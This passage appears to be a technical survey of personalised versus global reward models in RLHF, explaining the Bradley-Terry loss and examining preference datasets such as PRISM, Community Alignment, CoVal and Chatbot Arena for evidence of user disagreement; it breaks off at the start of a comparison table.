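# Personalised and global reward models when users disagree: the evidence from pluralistic preference data

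## What a reward model is and what personalising it means

A reward model scores an answer to a prompt by predicting how much people will like it. Companies that train language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which people's judgements of a model's answers determine how the model changes. Developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's judgements. But people often disagree about which of two answers is better, so some researchers have built personalised reward models, in which the score also depends on the user.

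### From choices to scores

Few people can write down everything that makes an answer good, but most can pick the better of two answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason developers learn a scoring function from judgements instead of writing one by hand. An annotator reads a prompt with two answers and chooses one, and the recorded choice is a preference pair. When annotators rank several answers at once, developers often split the ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four answers yields six pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse preferences about format and refusals and miss subtle differences in truthfulness.

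The common way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952 as a method for ranking competitors such as sports teams from the results of their matches, as Sun, Shen and Ton recount in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). In a reward model, answers take the place of teams. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

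P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible. For a single pair the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

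Suppose the model currently gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, so it predicts a 73% chance that a person will choose A. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person chooses A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if they choose B. Either way, the next training step shifts the scores in favour of the chosen answer, but the gradient is 2.7 times as large when the choice went against the prediction. Minimising the total loss over all the pairs is logistic regression on differences between scores.

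A reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores it gives to two answers to the same prompt. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores the chosen and rejected answers to one prompt at 101 and 100, and those to another prompt at 1 and 0. Both pairs produce the same predicted probability and the same loss, although the rejected answer to the first prompt scores far higher than the chosen answer to the second. Adding the same constant to all the scores for a prompt does not change the loss either. A score of 100 therefore has no meaning by itself, and researchers judge a reward model by how it orders answers to the same prompt.

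The Bradley-Terry model also carries an assumption about people. Sun and colleagues give one set of conditions under which it holds for a crowd of annotators: every answer has one true score, each annotator judges it with some personal bias, and the difference between the biases on the two answers is drawn independently from a logistic distribution for every comparison. On this reading, disagreement is noise around a shared truth, and enough data will average it out. An annotator who consistently prefers casual answers does not fit this description, because their biases are not independent from one comparison to the next.

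### From scores to answers

A developer can use a finished reward model without training the language model further. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters.

In RLHF proper the developer trains the language model itself. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The standard objective is the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the language model as it was before this stage. A setting that Halpern and colleagues write as β governs how weak the penalty is. In the ideal case, where training reaches the exact optimum, the result has a simple form:

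new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score).

A one-point lead in reward score multiplies the odds of one answer against another by 2.7 when β is 1, and by 148 when β is 5. Halpern and colleagues therefore conclude that errors which look minor in the reward model can become large ones in the language model. If the two scores are equal, the odds don't change, whatever the value of β.

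### One score for two tastes

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes two users who receive the same pair of answers. User A prefers the formal answer and user B prefers the casual one. A global model is a single Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to all users' pairs, with no record of who made each choice. If g is the formal answer's reward minus the casual answer's, A's choice contributes a loss of −log sigmoid(g) and B's contributes −log sigmoid(−g). Raising g lowers A's loss and raises B's. The total loss is smallest at g = 0, where the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred and each choice has a loss of 0.69.

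So the global model gives the two answers equal scores, even though both users have a preference. Training a language model on those scores would not change its mix of formal and casual answers.

If a share p of the choices favours the formal answer, and the model can freely set the gap between the two answers' scores, the best gap is log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero only for an exact tie. A 70-to-30 split gives a gap of 0.85. A 51-to-49 split gives only 0.04, but that is enough to decide every best-of-N selection between the two answers in the same direction. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 51-to-49 split to show that no policy that ignores who the user is does well. Always giving the more popular answer disappoints 49% of users every time, and mixing the answers in proportion disappoints everybody about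 half the time. The paper compares the global model to a single imaginary user whose preferences are the average of the population's.

That average counts each choice equally, rather than each person, so a user who labelled 200 pairs affects the shared scores ten times as often as one who labelled 20.

The example of A and B makes the global model look worse than it usually is. Most pairs of answers differ in more than tone, and the two users may agree about many of the other differences. Both would prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, for example. Suppose that correctness settles 80% of their choices and tone the other 20%. A global model that has learned about correctness but can only guess on tone still predicts 90% of the choices (the full 80% plus half of the 20%), so perfect knowledge of both users could add at most 10 percentage points. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in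 *When Personalization Meets Reality* that personalisation is needed only where users disagree, since ordinary training already captures shared preferences.

### Adding the user

Personalising a reward model means replacing the score r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y, with r(x, y, u), where u stands for the user. The rest of the Bradley-Terry model stays in place:

P(user u prefers A to B) = sigmoid(r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u)).

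The loss has the same form as before, but the training data need one more column, an identifier for the person who made each choice, which can be anonymous. The model can now score the formal answer 2 and the casual answer 0 for user A, and the reverse for user B. It then gives each user's actual choice a probability of 88%, and the loss per choice falls from 0.69 to 0.13.

Researchers have made the score depend on the user in many ways. At one extreme, they train a separate reward model for each user on that user's pairs alone. More common designs use everyone's pairs to learn shared features, which are scores for qualities of an answer such as formality or conciseness, and then learn user weights, which are how much each quality matters to a particular user. A user who has supplied only a few pairs can then still benefit from the features learned from other people's choices.

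Sharing of this kind matters because each user provides little preference data. A global model can pool the judgements of thousands of annotators, but the personal part of a personalised model has to be learned from one person, who must read and compare two answers for each judgement. In PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with language models, Lee and colleagues count an average of 5.7 conversations per user. With so little data, a model can easily fit chance patterns in a person's choices instead of their actual preferences.

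Much of the interest in personalised reward models comes from research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems that serve people with different values and perspectives. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the example of whether a city should have more car-free streets. A model with Overton pluralism sets out the whole range of reasonable positions on the question. A model with steerable pluralism answers faithfully from a specified perspective, such as that of a person who puts access for people with limited mobility first. A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

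Personalising fits the steerable form, with an individual user as the perspective, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes it there. Sorensen and colleagues also name customisation as an important use of steerable models. Wu and Bodhwani more cautiously treat personalisation as a separate field that overlaps with pluralistic alignment. They point out that a system can accurately predict one person's preferences without representing the disagreement in a population, and can closely match a population's answers without serving any one person well. Showing that a personalised reward model predicts its users' choices therefore establishes little about pluralism in the wider sense.

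### Testing the prediction on held-out choices

A model with a separate set of weights for every user will nearly always fit the training pairs better than a global model, because it has more numbers to adjust. The comparison therefore has to use held-out pairs, which were not used in training. The standard measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of those pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher, and guessing gives 50%.

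Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two answers' scores. Scoring the right answer 0.04 higher counts as much as scoring it 4 higher, and a narrow error counts the same as a large one. The averaging method can also change the result. Some researchers pool all the held-out pairs, which gives the most active users the most influence, while others compute an accuracy for each user and average those. In Xu and colleagues' comparison on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real people's choices between chatbots' answers, two methods had pooled accuracies and the rest had averages over users, so small differences between the two groups are hard to interpret.

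Personalised reward models can be tested on seen or unseen users. Seen users supplied training pairs, and the test is whether the model can predict their choices on new pairs. Unseen users supply only a few pairs after training, which the model uses to adapt to them before it is tested on other pairs of theirs. With shared features and user weights, adaptation usually means freezing the features and fitting only the new user's weights. The number of adaptation pairs varies widely between studies. Xu and colleagues used 12 per unseen user on Chatbot Arena, whereas Dong and colleagues tried 30, 100 and 300. Results for unseen users matter most for a product that gains new customers every day. If a user has supplied no pairs and the model has no other information about them, the sensible fallback is a score that reflects the whole population.

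Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, simulated the test with 60 artificial users, each given a known pattern of likes and dislikes over ten qualities. All the users judged the same answers, and on 37% of the distinct pairs, at least one user preferred the answer that another rejected. On held-out pairs, a global model reached a pairwise accuracy of 52%, barely better than guessing, while a model fitted to the user in question reached 91%. Scoring each user's pairs with a model fitted to a different user, picked at random, lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points, which shows that the gain came from having the right person's choices and not merely from fitting a model to one person at a time.

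Designers of artificial users decide how sharply those users disagree and how consistent their choices are. Real people share many preferences, sometimes contradict themselves, and provide few choices to learn from. We still need to test whether a personalised reward model also predicts a real person's held-out choices better than a global model does.

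## The PRISM dataset

To compare personalised and global reward models on real people, researchers need a record of who made each choice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) describes one such record, containing 8,011 conversations in which members of the public rated answers from 21 language models. Kirk and colleagues knew of no earlier dataset that linked such ratings to a detailed survey of the raters.

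### Who took part

The team recruited 1,500 English-speaking adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Data collection ran from 22 November to 22 December 2023. Participants earned £9 an hour, and the whole task took 70 minutes on average. All 1,500 filled in the survey, and 1,396 went on to hold conversations.

In the UK and the US, Prolific supplied samples roughly matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The match was imperfect, partly because two cyberattacks interrupted some participants and Prolific replaced them with other people. The team then dropped some participants to bring the proportions closer to the census, which left 243 people in the UK sample and 230 in the US sample. Elsewhere, the team ran a separate recruitment study for each country so that those with the most Prolific workers would not dominate.

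The participants were born in 75 countries, but 42% were born in the UK or the US. About 65% are white and 59% have a university degree. In some regions, the participants come mostly from one country. For example, 94% of those from the Middle East come from Israel.

### The survey

Before talking to any model, participants wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary AI how to behave and what they did not want to see. They also described their own values. Both texts average about 45 words. *PRISM-X* (2026) reproduces the values statement of one participant, a retired man aged 55 to 64, who wrote that people are stronger in unity and more likely to reach their goals by working together. The survey also asked about demographics and experience with language models.

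Participants then used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how important various qualities are in an AI. Factual accuracy, good writing and helpfulness had average ratings between 86 and 89. Opinions differed much more on whether an AI should reflect the participant's own values or culture, where the average was 54 and the standard deviation 26. Some free-text comments directly contradict each other. One participant wanted an AI that is "human-like", and another wanted one that "doesn't pretend to be human".

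After each conversation, participants rated how much the same qualities had influenced their choice of answer. Kirk and colleagues found that these ratings correlated only weakly with the survey answers. People may not know what sways them, or the models may not have offered what they wanted. The topic also matters, since someone who cares about safety has little reason to think about it when asking for a recipe. A developer who personalises a model from a questionnaire alone could miss much of what drives a person's choices.

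### The conversations

The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations, two each of three types. In an unguided conversation, the participant could talk about anything. In a values-guided one, they chose a topic important to them, such as work, religion or family. In a controversy-guided one, they chose a topic that people in their community or country would disagree about.

Participants began each conversation by writing a prompt in their own words. The system sent it to four of the 21 models, picked at random, and showed the answers without naming the models. If a model failed or took more than 30 seconds, the participant saw fewer than four answers. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The system stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number to discourage participants from anchoring later ratings on earlier ones.

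The highest-scoring model was then used for the rest of the conversation, with ties broken at random. Participants had to write at least one more prompt. For each further prompt, they rated two answers from that model. The two differed only because language models choose their words partly at random. These answers were more alike than the four opening ones, and their scores were closer together. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns. At the end, participants wrote a comment on what had been good, bad or missing.

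The 8,011 conversations contain 27,172 interactions (a prompt and the answers to it) and 68,371 rated answers. Of those answers, 30,049 were to opening prompts and 38,322 came in later turns.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) points out that the person who starts a PRISM conversation also rates the answers, so the ratings don't come from annotators judging a stranger's prompt. PRISM's creators steered people towards values and controversies, where they expected the most disagreement, so the dataset probably contains more disagreement than everyday chatbot use does. This matters when comparing global and personalised models.

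### Do groups ask for different things?

Kirk and colleagues' first case study tested whether different people start different conversations. They used software to group the opening prompts by meaning, and about 70% fell into 22 topics, including abortion, recipes and the Israel–Palestine conflict. They then estimated how the chance of raising each topic varied with gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion, while controlling for the type of conversation.

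Of 638 estimated differences between groups, 73 were significant at the 99% level, compared with about six expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and participants over 55 asked about elections and travel more often than those under 25. But these effects were small, and demographic group was a poor predictor of what people asked about. On average, the analysis explained 3% of the variation in whether a prompt belonged to a topic, even with conversation type included.

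### Do groups prefer different models?

For the second case study, the researchers ranked the 21 models by the ratings of different groups. They used only opening turns, from 1,246 participants who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. The ranking is based on a hypothetical person who moves from model to model. At each step, the person is offered a random challenger and switches to it with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins against the current model. A model's score is the share of time the person spends with it in the long run.

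The model rankings changed with both the participant group and the topic. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, the smallest Llama 2 model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, while the opposite was true of Claude 2.

These shifts are weaker evidence of differences between groups than they look. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 people, chance alone made the order of the top ten models uncertain. Only 60 participants in the whole dataset were born in Asia, so a fall of seven places in that group could be largely noise. Groups may also rate models differently because they ask about different things. The paper gives the example of men asking more about aliens, a subject GPT-4 might handle poorly. Restricting the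 analysis to people with equal numbers of each conversation type reduces this problem, but doesn't remove it.

The researchers also looked for features of an answer that affected its score across all participants. Scores were 2.7 points higher for every extra 100 characters and 9 points lower when the model refused to engage. A global reward model can learn such shared tastes without knowing who the user is. But all the measured features together explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The remaining 94% includes personal taste, the quality of the content, differences in how people use the slider, and noise.

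### How the choice of raters changes who is well served

In the third case study, the researchers examined what happens when some people choose a model for everybody. They let different groups pick their favourite among the 21 existing models and checked how well each choice suited other people. Ideally, they would have trained a separate language model on each group's feedback.

The PRISM researchers repeatedly drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the US sample and found the model with the highest average rating in each draw. They also drew 100 people from only the men, only the white participants, or only those aged 45 or over. They then measured the average rating that a population gave the selected model, and how often its members rated that model highest when they saw it. They repeated this for the UK, with similar results.

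Smaller groups of raters were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. All-male panels also did worse for the whole US sample than representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people appeared to do slightly better than representative panels on average across the whole population, but worse for non-white participants. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the white panels and missed the harm to the minority.

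The case study cannot show why the panels differed. Groups may have different tastes, or they may talk about different subjects and so favour the models that are good at those subjects. The samples are also too small to represent each group reliably.

No single model suited most people most of the time. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of receiving the highest rating when a participant saw it alongside three randomly chosen others. Participants did share some preferences, since that chance would be 25% if all the models were equally good.

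The PRISM data don't show that each person has a different favourite model. The average participant rated 14 of the models and gave about 21 ratings in opening turns, or between one and two per model, which is too few to establish anyone's favourite. The same person might also prefer one model for a recipe and another for a debate about immigration. None of the three case studies trained a reward model or tried to predict an individual's choices.

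### From ratings to pairs

PRISM contains scores, which must be converted into preference pairs to fit a Bradley-Terry model. Of two answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher score counts as preferred. If a participant gives four answers scores of 80, 60, 57 and 20, the answer with 80 is preferred in three of the six pairs.

Raw scores are hard to compare between participants. One person may use the top half of the slider and another the bottom half, and Kirk and colleagues point out that it is impossible to tell from the data whether the second person is stricter or received worse answers. Converting the scores to pairwise comparisons avoids this problem, because the order of one person's scores does not depend on which part of the slider they use. But the conversion discards how strongly the person preferred one answer, which was one of the team's reasons for collecting scores.

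A gap of 3 points between two scores may be noise. To estimate the noise, Kirk and colleagues found 44 cases in which one participant had rated two or more identical answers to the same prompt, usually because two related models had produced the same text. The scores differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1. They recommend treating two answers as tied if their scores are within 5 to 10 points of each other. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) forms all the pairs of answers within each turn and drops those less than 10 points apart.

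The 5.8 points probably understate how inconsistent people are, because in nearly all these cases the participant saw the identical answers side by side. The same person might rate them quite differently a week later, but PRISM has no repeat ratings of that kind. It is therefore little help in estimating the noise ceiling, the highest pairwise accuracy any model could reach given that people do not always repeat their own choices.

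### Why the pairs are not independent

Six pairs from one turn contain less information than six pairs from six different prompts. If the four answers in the example are ranked A, B, C and D from best to worst, then knowing that A beat B, B beat C and C beat D is enough to work out the other three results, because numerical scores put the answers in a consistent order. If D scored badly because it was a refusal, that single reaction produces three of the six pairs. All six also share a prompt, so they provide no evidence of what the person wants on other subjects.

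Later turns add new prompts, but these usually continue the same discussion. Both answers also come from the same model, so users mostly choose between two versions of a similar answer.

If researchers choose test pairs at random, the training data may contain "A beat B" and "B beat D" from the same conversation as the test pair "A beat D". A model could then get the test pair right by remembering those answers, without having learned anything general about the user. Holding out whole conversations prevents this.

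### How little PRISM records about one person

Dividing the totals by the 1,396 people who held conversations gives the following averages. The pairs include near-ties.

| | Whole dataset | Average per person |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 8,011 | 5.7 |
| Prompts | 27,172 | 19 |
| Rated answers | 68,371 | 49 |
| Pairs from opening turns | 42,306 | 30 |
| Pairs from later turns | 19,161 | 14 |

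The 44 pairs per person provide less information than 44 independent pairs would. Suppose we measure a reward model's accuracy for one user, and its successes on pairs from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.2. With about eight pairs per conversation, the standard formula for clustered data gives an effective sample size of about 19. The 0.2 is only illustrative, but any positive correlation makes the effective sample size smaller than 44.

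Dropping near-ties reduces the data further. Ryan and colleagues filtered PRISM and Chatbot Arena to build PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark for personalised reward models. The median user in its PRISM portion has 22 pairs from five conversations. Dong and colleagues' larger settings, which use 100 and 300 pairs to adapt to each user, would require several times as many pairs as that user has.

The variety of subjects makes the shortage worse. A typical participant had two conversations about controversial topics, perhaps one on abortion and one on a local election. From these and four conversations on other subjects, a reward model has to infer how the person wants an AI to handle controversial topics in general.

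### Almost nobody judged the same answers

The most direct way to see whether people disagree is to have several of them judge the same answers to the same prompt. PRISM has almost no such overlap because participants wrote their own prompts. Of the 8,011 opening prompts, 7,811 are distinct.

Some of the distinct prompts have nearly the same meaning. Kirk and colleagues grouped prompts that differed only slightly in wording and found 273 groups averaging 3.8 prompts each, or about 1,030 prompts in all (13% of the total). The largest groups at their strictest grouping setting were greetings such as "Hello", but 14 prompts asked whether God exists, half from religious participants and half from non-religious ones.

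Even people who typed the same prompt rarely saw the same answers. If two people each received four of the 21 models at random, the chance that they had two or more models in common is only about 15%. Answers from a shared model would often have differed in wording too.

PRISM contains only 40 cases in which two or more participants rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt. Twenty-six of those cases had only two raters, and many of the prompts were greetings. The highest and lowest scores for the same answer differed by 35.4 points on average, about six times the gap when one person rated identical text twice. For example, three people asked whether God exists and received the one-word answer "yes". One gave it 71 and the other two gave it 17.

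This comparison suggests that people really differ, but it does not measure how often they would choose differently. A participant who gives everything low scores can rate answers 35 points below another participant and still rank every pair in the same order. Observing the kind of disagreement that a Bradley-Terry model represents would require two people to compare the same two answers, and such cases must be even rarer.

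In PRISM, differences between users are mixed up with differences between their prompts. If one participant favours blunt answers about taxes and another favours gentle answers about divorce, their tastes may differ, or both may think that divorce calls for more tact. A reward model can separate these explanations only by finding patterns across many prompts and users.

### Limits of the data

Kirk and colleagues discuss several other limits. Almost all the text is in English. When *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) restricted its analysis to English-language conversations, 7,960 of the 8,011 remained. All the participants were paid online workers, who use the internet more than most people and chose to take part in a study of AI.

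The models' answers in PRISM are short, averaging 89 words. The researchers told the models to write at most 50 words, to reduce how much participants had to read and to keep length from influencing the scores. Most answers exceeded that limit, and length still influenced the scores. Some answers stop mid-sentence because the system capped their length. PRISM therefore contains little evidence about preferences over long documents. Few of its conversations involve programming.

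The ratings may not always reflect which answer a participant would want in daily life. Participants knew the top-rated model would continue the conversation, and some may have rated an offensive or provocative one highest because it was more fun to talk to. The authors write that, in hindsight, it might have been better to make participants rank the answers, or to collect both rankings and ratings.

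The models date from 2023 and include GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. Newer ones had appeared by the time the team published the dataset. Training had also made most of the 21 models cautious or neutral on political questions. A participant who wanted an AI to take sides may never have seen an answer that did, in which case their ratings could not show that preference.

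## Other collections of individual preferences

People can reveal a preference only if the answers they choose between differ in the relevant way. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that language models' default answers are often too alike for this, so they collected the Community Alignment dataset to get round the problem. It has more choices per person than PRISM, and many of its annotators judged the same answers. Other researchers have used votes from a public website, judgements from professional labellers, or simulated users.

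### Why default answers hide differences of taste

Zhang and colleagues first surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with stage fright, and picked one of four answers to each. One answer was the default from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model. The other three usually covered the two ends and the middle of a value dimension. Most prompts used one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular-rational values, and the second from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values.

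Preferences varied widely within each of the five countries but differed little between them. The team then had 21 recent language models answer the same prompts, and used GPT-4o to judge which values the answers expressed. In English, nearly all the models scored as secular and self-expressive, a combination that matched only 41% of the participants' scores. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set contained at least one traditional answer 15% of the time on average, and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably make such answers more common.

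The 41% figure probably overstates how poorly the default answers suit people. The main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant chose the default Llama answer, which Americans did 61% of the time. That leaves each American only five or six choices across the two dimensions, so part of the spread between people must be noise. The evidence that the models' answers cover a narrow range does not depend on those choices.

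To test whether this narrow range prevents learning, the researchers took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three versions of the candidate answers:

- four answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote independently
- PRISM's original answers, from up to four of its 21 models
- four answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote together, after an instruction to make them "represent diverse values".

They call the last method negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. When asked "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o began all four independent answers with "Of course!" With negatively correlated sampling, one answer agreed to chat, another offered to talk through the unfinished task, and a third suggested working for just five minutes.

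GPT-4o then labelled each set as if it were a user who cared about a single value, for example by always choosing the most traditional answer. The team trained Llama models on these choices and measured the win rate, which is how often the judge found the trained model's answers more traditional than the original model's. A win rate of 50% means the model learned nothing. One training method was direct preference optimisation, which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. For the smaller of the two Llama models trained this way, the win rate for traditional values was 49% with independent answers, 56% with PRISM's answers and 81% with negatively correlated ones. For survival values, the figures were 51%, 62% and 81%.

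Negatively correlated sampling did better in nearly all the comparisons. When the researchers merely showed the smaller model ten examples of survival-oriented choices, it reached 43%, compared with 49% with PRISM's answers.

This experiment suggests that a personalised reward model would learn little about these values from PRISM, even if PRISM's users held them firmly. But PRISM's answers still differ in length, tone and willingness to engage, and the experiment did not test whether a model can learn those preferences. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge weaker evidence that their method helps with preferences beyond the two dimensions. Deliberately varied answers also have a drawback for comparing global and personalised models, because people will probably disagree about them more often than about an ordinary chatbot's answers.

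### Community Alignment and other sets with shared prompts

Community Alignment contains 233,319 choices by 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries, who worked in two waves in 2025. About two thirds of the choices concern text in languages other than English. Annotators were told to rely only on their own opinions. Each conversation lasted two to four turns, and at every turn the annotator picked the best of four answers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the answers, using negatively correlated sampling except for one default answer in each opening turn.

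The median annotator completed 26 conversations and made 67 choices, compared with 6 and 19 in PRISM. A choice among four answers gives three preference pairs, so 67 choices give about 200 pairs. Like PRISM's pairs, these are not independent, and a choice does not show how the annotator would rank the other three answers.

Annotators wrote some of the opening prompts and all the later ones. The researchers prepared the other opening prompts, and at least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts. (The team prepared only 1,146 prompts in English, so this total must count translations or different sets of answers separately.) This overlap lets researchers separate differences between people from differences between their prompts, which PRISM rarely allows.

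However, the shared prompts cover mild subjects such as writing, travel and planning. The researchers excluded politics, health and human rights when generating the prompts. There are therefore no shared prompts on the subjects where PRISM's creators expected the most disagreement.

Using a single model to write all the answers removes one confounder, the differences in style between models. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained global reward models on PRISM and on an English-language part of Community Alignment. In PRISM, the strongest influence on how well the reward model handled a pair was which models wrote the two answers. The reward model had learned to recognise the style of popular models.

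In Community Alignment, Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward models did much worse on new pairs from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in the second wave of recruitment. Neither their English nor their topics explained the gap. A personalised reward model could likewise pick up differences between recruitment waves and so appear to have learned individual tastes.

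Zhang and colleagues describe Community Alignment as the first preference dataset in which annotators share prompts. Annotators also share prompts in MultiPref, a dataset used in *ResponseRank* (2025), where four people judged each of the 10,461 pairs and the 227 annotators averaged about 184 judgements each. Four judgements per pair can reveal a disagreement but are too few to estimate how a population would split.

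OpenAI released CoVal in January 2026 (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). Around 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts on value-laden subjects, with about 17 participants per prompt. The answers deliberately expressed different viewpoints. Each ranking gives six pairwise comparisons, so one person could supply up to 120.

One CoVal prompt is about whether people should stop eating beef. Of the 14 people who ranked the answers, seven put a balanced summary first and five preferred an answer stressing personal choice. But 12 of the 14 gave last or joint-last place to the answer telling everyone to stop. A global reward model could learn that shared dislike, but not which of the two popular answers each person prefers.

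### Many users with few choices, or few users with many

Chatbot Arena is closer to everyday use, because visitors to its website type any prompt they like, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Personalisation researchers usually use a public dataset of 33,000 of these conversations from 13,383 users, about 2.5 each. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) found only 115 users with at least 25 votes. Ryan and colleagues removed prompts with little scope for personalisation, pairs on which AI judges agreed, and users with fewer than five pairs. That left 131 users, with a median of seven pairs each.

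Gârbacea and colleagues ranked 20 language models separately for each of 115 active users. With one ranking method, the average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was only 0.04, and they conclude that overall rankings fail most users. The low correlation is weak evidence that users' tastes differ, because the average user asked 59 questions and so saw each model only about six times. A second ranking method gave an average correlation of 0.43 from the same votes, which suggests that much of the apparent disagreement depends on how the method handles sparse data. The significance tests compare the correlations with zero, but a better baseline would be the correlation that users with identical tastes would produce from so few votes.

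The Reddit TL;DR dataset, from 2020, has few annotators but thousands of labels from each. Annotators compared two summaries of a Reddit post. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) removed people with fewer than 50 labels, which left 40 annotators with about 3,750 pairs each. It limited training to 100 or 150 pairs for each user seen in training, to imitate a realistic shortage of data, but kept the full test sets. With thousands of test pairs, researchers can measure a model's accuracy for one person much more precisely than with the 22 pairs of a typical PRISM user in Ryan and colleagues' benchmark.

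But summarising a post is a narrow task that leaves less room for personal taste than a conversation about religion would. Dong and colleagues studied the five most active TL;DR annotators. On 49% of the pairs, at least one of them disagreed with the others, yet the majority's choice matched each annotator's own choice 81% to 87% of the time. Even a perfect personalised model could therefore beat the majority vote by at most 19 percentage points for any of the five, and some of that gap must be inconsistency in the annotators' choices.

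### People who judge on someone else's behalf

Some recent datasets contain human labels but do not record anyone's own preferences. For *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) expanded 20 real profiles into a large set of invented people and selected 200 of them. Nine evaluators read a profile and a question, then chose the answer that best suited the invented person and was most helpful. The majority's choice became the label. For the medium and hard cases, the team discarded pairs on which the evaluators agreed too little.

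The resulting 8,298 cases test whether a model can match an answer to a description, which is useful for in-context personalisation, but not whether a reward model learns a person's taste from past choices. A real retired teacher may also want something quite different from what nine strangers expect one to want.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) has a similar limitation. Each pair has one answer that follows a user's list of requirements and one that violates it, and the user does not choose between them. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators judged material about other people. They marked about 20% of the attributes in users' profiles as relevant, while language models doing the same task marked 40% to 60%. Replacing human judges with language models can make personal details seem more relevant than people find them.

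### How researchers simulate users

Simulated users can label any number of pairs, and all of them can judge the same answers. PersonalLLM, a dataset from 2024, starts with eight existing reward models and treats each as a user. Dong and colleagues explain that mixing them creates further users. In the simplest form, a simulated user's score for an answer is a weighted average:

score for user u = w₁ × (score from model 1) + … + w₈ × (score from model 8).

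Suppose one reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, while a second scores A at −1 and B at 3. A user who weights the first model at 90% and the second at 10% prefers A, by 1.7 to 1.2, but a user who weights them at 70% and 30% prefers B, by 1.6 to 1.1.

This construction has the same form as a personalised reward model with shared features and user weights, so such a model has an advantage on PersonalLLM that it may not have with real people. The simulated users also differ from one another as reward models do, which may not be how people differ. In Dong and colleagues' version, at least one user disagreed with the others on 87% of pairs, but at least 30% of users opposed the majority on only 16%. One user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time.

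In P-SOUPS (2023), users have opposing instructions about expertise, informativeness and style. One user might want an answer a child could follow, and another an answer for experts. A language model writes answers to suit different combinations of these instructions. The three two-way choices allow eight combinations, although Dong and colleagues' statistics list six users. Those users disagree about practically every pair of answers. The majority's choice matches each user's only 51% to 59% of the time, so a global reward model can learn almost nothing from the data.

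Other simulations start from UltraFeedback, a set of answers from several language models that GPT-4 rated separately for qualities including helpfulness and honesty. Researchers simulate one user who always prefers the more helpful answer and another who always prefers the more honest one. Some versions keep only pairs on which the simulated users disagree. If two such users label equal numbers of these pairs, no global model can exceed 50% accuracy.

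All three designs usually make users perfectly consistent, so they mainly test whether a method can recover known preferences.

### The collections compared

| Collection | Who judged | Labels per person | Several judges for the same answers? | Real people judging for themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,396 paid participants | About 44 pairs (mean) | Almost never | Yes, on their own prompts |
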